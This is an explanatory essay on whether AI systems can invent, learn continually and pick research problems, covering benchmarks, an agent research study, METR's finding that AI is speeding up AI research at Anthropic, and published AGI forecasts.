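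The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were combined and 8% were modified. Perhaps 40 hours was too short, or a known method was the safest way to a high score. A test on which experts also score zero for invention can't reveal a gap between them and the models, so this result isn't strong evidence that the models can't invent.

*TasteVal* also doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Two other benchmarks come closer to testing this. In Anthropic's TASTE, a model sees pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about which idea is better.

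In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Hassabis's time-machine test over a shorter period. They gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This method doesn't need a collection of historical texts, but it rewards a model for proposing what other researchers are about to propose. A brilliant proposal that nobody else had would score badly, as general relativity would have against the physics papers of 1912.

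### Six days on somebody else's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could answer a question that has no automatic score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors had worked on them for months. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data that no longer resembles what it learned from. An agent couldn't look up either answer because the papers were unpublished, and their authors were unusually well qualified to grade what it found.

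The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. Their goal was a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines with almost no human help. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the agents' two papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The best mark either paper got was 3 out of 4, for originality. The methods were a bigger problem, and one reviewer called them "bizarre, and hard to understand".

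Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures through the agents' logs. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents received AI reviews that identified many of the flaws the human authors later found, but they added caveats instead of changing course. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

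Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same way, so the harness probably didn't cause the failures. Both models are now out of date, though. In September, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR's judgement is weak evidence about these failures, because they occurred on work that couldn't be checked against anything.

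By contrast, agents did better than human researchers in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them a different unsolved problem, in which a weak model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. Those agents had a score that went up when an idea worked, while the six-day agents had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment.

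### Letting the system choose

In all of these tests with real systems, people chose the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) left more of that choice to an agent. In the first run during development, which had no set field, the agent came up with only two questions, picked one about probability and finished after about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

Small changes to the instructions then went along with large changes in the agents' interests. In one run restricted to computer science, 7 of 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage and similar constraints that the instructions had placed on the agent's own work. When Fujimura lifted the restriction and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates concerned society, and the agent studied how industrial chemicals in drinking water are monitored. Other parts of the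 instructions changed too, so these weren't controlled comparisons. Still, the agents seem to have taken most of their sense of what mattered from a sentence or two of human text. People also take their interests from their surroundings, but two people with the same surroundings usually differ more than two copies of a model do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews work that includes a finding that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people.

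After fixing the instructions, Fujimura reported five runs in a row without discarding any. Each run produced a question and a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a conference workshop. No human expert in the relevant fields graded the questions, so we don't know whether any of them was worth asking.

The table shows which of the five steps of invention each test measures.

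| Test | Choosing the problem | Central idea | Working it out | Checking the result | Judging that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace Test | No | Only that designers can't explain it | No | No | No |
| 1911 test | Only with an open prompt | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, history has done so |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | Yes | Yes | Lean does it | No, Bloom did so |
| TasteVal | No | Partly | Experiment design only | Yes | No |
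| Six-day study | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fujimura's runs | Yes, but no expert graded it | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI reviewers only |

None of them covers the choice of problem well, and ARC-AGI-4 won't either if its designers write the tasks. It is easy to let a system choose, as Fujimura did, but very hard to score the choice, because a question is good only if its answer turns out to matter.

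Researchers could test for invention by collecting questions from AI systems and human researchers, with no topic set, and paying people to work on a random sample without telling them where each question came from. The sample has to be random because first impressions of research ideas are unreliable. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study, the AI's lead over the experts disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. Years later, someone would count how many unconnected groups had used each answer.

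The sample would also have to be large. Suppose 1 in 20 questions from good researchers turns out to be important. Among 20 such questions, the chance that none is important is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an AI system that scored zero might be just as good as the researchers. With 100 questions from each side, that chance falls below 1%. But the test would then require paying for 200 research projects and waiting perhaps five years for the results, by which time the model would no longer be in use.

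## Does transformative AI have to wait for these capabilities?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes effects, so a system could be transformative while lacking abilities that every adult has. Its effects could also be indirect. If present systems speed up AI research enough, their successors might acquire continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention within a few years.

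### Do the three depend on one another?

Invention seems to depend on lasting learning in people, but machines needn't work the same way. Inventors have usually spent years on a problem and remember which approaches failed. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist, and his colleagues asked people with amnesia to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a tropical beach, and most did much worse than people with normal memories. But the brain damage that ruined their memories may have harmed their imaginations separately.

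The minimum spanning tree result shows fairly clearly that one step of invention doesn't require continual learning. GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas, even though a released model's weights don't normally change during use. Published papers probably contained most of the background it needed. Choosing a problem, or knowing when to persist with one, may depend more on experience. In the six-day study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. Many researchers stop doing this only after they have missed a good result because of it.

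Open-endedness seems to need a lasting memory, but that memory can be almost anywhere. Most organisms learn little, and evolution preserves its successes in genes. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a model with frozen weights and stored its successes in an archive, and it performed worse without the archive. Science also depends on memory outside any individual, since no scientist remembers more than a small part of it.

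Open-endedness doesn't strictly require an inventor, because evolution is open-ended and never had one. But evolution took billions of years, which is too slow for a company developing new medicines. Continual learning requires neither open-endedness nor autonomous invention. For example, Cursor's Tab model keeps learning which edits programmers accept, and nobody expects it to invent anything.

A developer could probably build these abilities separately. A strong enough research system might also develop the missing ones. Continual learning looks like the easiest to get this way, because researchers can already score whether a system improves with practice and whether it forgets old skills, and AI progresses fastest on problems that can be scored. The solution could be a clever combination of replay, sparse memory and notes, with no new concept needed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the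 best model was already more efficient than experts at finding good combinations of known methods. Open-endedness has no agreed score, and it may take years to find out whether an AI chose a question worth asking.

### The case that they are bottlenecks

Richard Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say, when they should learn what will happen. He also thinks the world is too big for any agent to stop learning. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against his first view, since no person had ever said most of what is in it. It counts much less against the second, because theorems stay true and a model that has stopped learning loses little by not keeping up. If such a model ran a shop, it would soon be out of date about its customers, suppliers and rivals.

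Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before leaving to found his own company, thinks that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, a persistent memory and the ability to plan. He likes to compare them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 115 trillion bytes

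That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. But much of what a child sees repeats what they saw the day before, so bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The argument is also more convincing for a robot plumber than for an AI that studies other AIs.

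LeCun also argues that errors compound over long tasks. If a model has a chance *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it would finish 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. This assumes that the model never notices a mistake and goes back. Under that assumption, Claude's 11 days of work on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been hopeless, but Claude had a proof checker to reject bad steps. In the task involving Basil Halperin's iTunes playlists, the only checker was Halperin himself, who had to watch for three hours.

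Gary Marcus's position has moved a little. In December 2025, he said that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, though AGI could (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, he called it impressive and probably a genuine advance (Marcus, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He was especially pleased by how it played ARC Prize's games. In one of them, Astra wrote a compact description of the level, with the position of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and used it to plan. Marcus felt vindicated, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind.

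Marcus may be entitled to that, but it also weakens the case for a bottleneck, because the component he thought was missing appeared in a product descended from the systems he had been criticising. He replies that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and expects Astra to do best in verifiable domains and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The evidence since September mostly supports his view of where the strengths are, though it can't show that the weaknesses will last.

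### The case for going round them

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, has a mathematical model of how AI could automate its own development. First AI takes over the coding, then it gets better at choosing experiments. Once it is better than the best human researchers, it speeds up the development of its successors, which then speed up development further. Continual learning isn't a separate hurdle in this model. The group assumes that if AI needs it, researchers, who will increasingly be AIs, will find it along the way.

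In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75%, which would move the transition to roughly August 2027 through the end of 2028, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. They also expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay progress, before accounting for any help from AI.

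People at the AI laboratories tend to agree that there is no fundamental obstacle to transformative AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Dario Amodei thinks training before release and learning in context may be enough, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also run or work for companies that depend on this view being right.

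One objection is that an automated researcher will improve only what it can measure. It might produce models that are better and better at mathematics but no better at video editing, because it has no quick and reliable way to score video editing. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If the only way to tell whether a model learns on the job is to employ it for six months, even a million AI researchers will have to wait six months for the result.

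The best reply is that researchers can simulate a job, as several benchmarks from 2026 already do, and get through six simulated months in days. A rough score may also be good enough, since developers made models much better at conversation without ever having a perfect measure of it. But a method that works in a simulated office might fail in a real one, and Marcus doubts this kind of transfer.

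### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

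The main public measure is an Anthropic version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the recent pace at 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

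In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it did so. The finding also surprised people who had been following the subject closely, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

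If progress as a whole has doubled, AI must be helping individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material. Her reasoning starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

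Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 without faster growth in compute, software has to contribute 3 units, three times as much as before. Better software in turn requires both people and experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

software progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling software progress takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to that estimate.

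Self-reports like that may be inaccurate. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same steps require software to contribute 1.8 times as much and labour to rise about 3.2 times. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

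Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly double the fastest pace sustained before AI helped much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

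This evidence strongly suggests that AI can speed up AI research before it has the three abilities. Models that still learn unreliably from experience, and have yet to pose an important new question, appear to have doubled the pace of progress at one leading company. People chose the goals, and both people and software checked the work.

Progress on the index is much weaker evidence about whether the loop will produce the missing abilities, because the index consists largely of tasks with clear answers. A company could double its rate of progress on such an index while its models got no better at learning an office's habits. METR also judged in September that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

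### What OpenAI's pretraining data add

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before the later rounds of training, measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

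AI assistance could explain the change, but it could also be that people had ideas at the usual rate and OpenAI put them all into practice together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden contribution from AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve may be an artefact of measurement. The curve is therefore much weaker evidence about automated research than METR's work at Anthropic is.

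Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet models learned to reason at length during that time. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Further training of much the same kind of network thus produced an ability that many critics had considered missing, and continual learning might arrive in the same way.

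Perplexity can't show whether transformative AI has arrived. It measures the predictions of a frozen model, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. It also doesn't closely track the broader capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models benefit from writing more before they answer.

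Three of the four measures that Epoch AI used to look for acceleration sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has no outside tools and gets five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Much real work, such as negotiation, also allows few attempts.

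### What the forecasts assume

Several well-known forecasts now put some form of AGI within about five years, but they disagree about what has to happen first.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What counts | What it assumes about the three abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet, 2025 | About five years | Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Systems must adapt to what they haven't seen |
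| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Continual learning and scientific creativity are both needed, and will come |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Ordinary learning is needed, but exceptional invention isn't |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | Superintelligence | AI can automate AI research before it can learn a job as people do |

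Chollet had already cut his estimate from about ten years to about five in 2025, after models began to adapt to new puzzles while answering. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he guessed that a leading model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how hard developers targeted it. It took six months, and he said that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. He had helped design the test, so he was very well placed to forecast progress on it.

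Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave his estimate on 25 November, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI, which would also match the achievements of the most exceptional people. When he explained the distinction in late 2025, he said models were still bad at learning new skills over a long period. His forecast is therefore partly a prediction that developers will fix this in 2027. Hassabis's later date is for something closer to Legg's full AGI, so it doesn't imply that he is more pessimistic.

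Patel's forecast differs most from the others in its reasoning. He still thinks that models can't learn on the job, but this weakness barely affects his dates now that he expects automated research to arrive first.

### How earlier predictions have fared

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

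Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The worst forecasting errors concerned new mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". People make the same kind of claim about invention, and in this case it was badly wrong.

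Claims that AI lacks an ability have held up better where nobody has a clean test for it. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. Patel still can't hand over his editing to AI. Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026, and less than a month of the year remains. Models have begun to improve with practice at a board game, which is progress, but few people would call it a satisfying solution. If Todd's rule about company leaders also holds for their researchers, something promised within a year could take up to three, and the solution would arrive by the end of 2028.

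The record of past predictions probably exaggerates how wrong the sceptics have been. It includes only predictions with clear outcomes, which are mostly about benchmarks and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. Nobody can yet score a prediction that AI won't choose good research questions. It seems fair to distrust anyone who says that AI will take decades to pass a particular test with checkable answers, but there have been few chances to check similar predictions about abilities that lack such a test.

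### If people are the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

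Suppose developing a drug takes one year of laboratory research and nine years of trials, manufacturing and approval. An AI that did the research in a day would cut the total by only 10%. Cutting it much further would require regulators to accept different evidence and hospitals to run trials differently. In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the factories around it.

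Kapoor also worked on the six-day study, which is some of the best evidence for what the three of them call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think institutions would have to adapt before even an AI with all three abilities could be transformative, and that if institutions adapted well, AI could transform a great deal without those abilities. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, however the technical argument is resolved.

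This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but weaker for the AI companies, which are few, rich and very willing to reorganise themselves around their own products. If METR is right, Anthropic has already done so. A feedback loop inside a few companies could therefore advance far before slower institutions had much influence over it, and the resulting AI systems might then be good enough to do some of the work of reorganising those institutions.

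The two kinds of bottleneck also overlap. Organisations are slow to adopt AI partly because somebody has to write down how everything works, and a system that learned on the job would pick up much of it unaided. Solving continual learning would speed up the organisational change that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect to be slow. It wouldn't help with laws, professional licences or managers who don't want to change.

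### Do the goalposts keep moving?

People who think AGI has arrived, or nearly has, often complain that critics invent a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. ARC Prize is easy to accuse of this because it has released three versions of its benchmark, AI has beaten all of them, and a fourth is coming. In 2024 it promoted the first version as the only benchmark that measured progress towards general intelligence, so readers could reasonably have expected a high score to settle something about whether AI had reached it.

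ARC Prize's defence is that it never said passing any one version of its test would mean AGI had arrived. When o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, Chollet wrote that people would know AGI had arrived once it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that rule, each success is supposed to be followed by a new test of the tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI, until nobody can create another.

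This is a good defence of the first three versions, whose puzzles and games many ordinary people could solve. It may not work for the fourth, because a test of coming up with really new ideas could easily be hard for most people too. ARC-AGI-4 will fit Chollet's rule if it requires only small inventions that an ordinary person can manage in an afternoon. Otherwise the complaint will be fair, because ARC Prize will be measuring something beyond the human level it started with.

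Critics can also change the standard after a system has met it, by arguing that the result doesn't count. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Such objections are sometimes correct, as with the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another. But Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score came from general-purpose memory features, and anyone who rejects that result should say in advance what result they would accept.

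Marcus and Miles Brundage set their ten tasks in December 2024 and gave AI until the end of 2027. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem sorts the tasks into four that an ordinary adult might manage, two that need an expert and four at the limit of human ability. The last group includes Nobel-calibre discoveries made "with little or no human involvement", so the Riemann proof wouldn't count, because Levent Alpöge contributed so much to it.

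In September, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That is debatable for at least two of them. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Astra does this in ARC Prize's games, though those are slow, flat and simple compared with commercial games. Another is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude has done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the hardest proofs anyone could have chosen, but one success doesn't show that it can do the same for arbitrary proofs. Although the list can no longer change, people can still disagree about what counts as "almost any" and "arbitrary".
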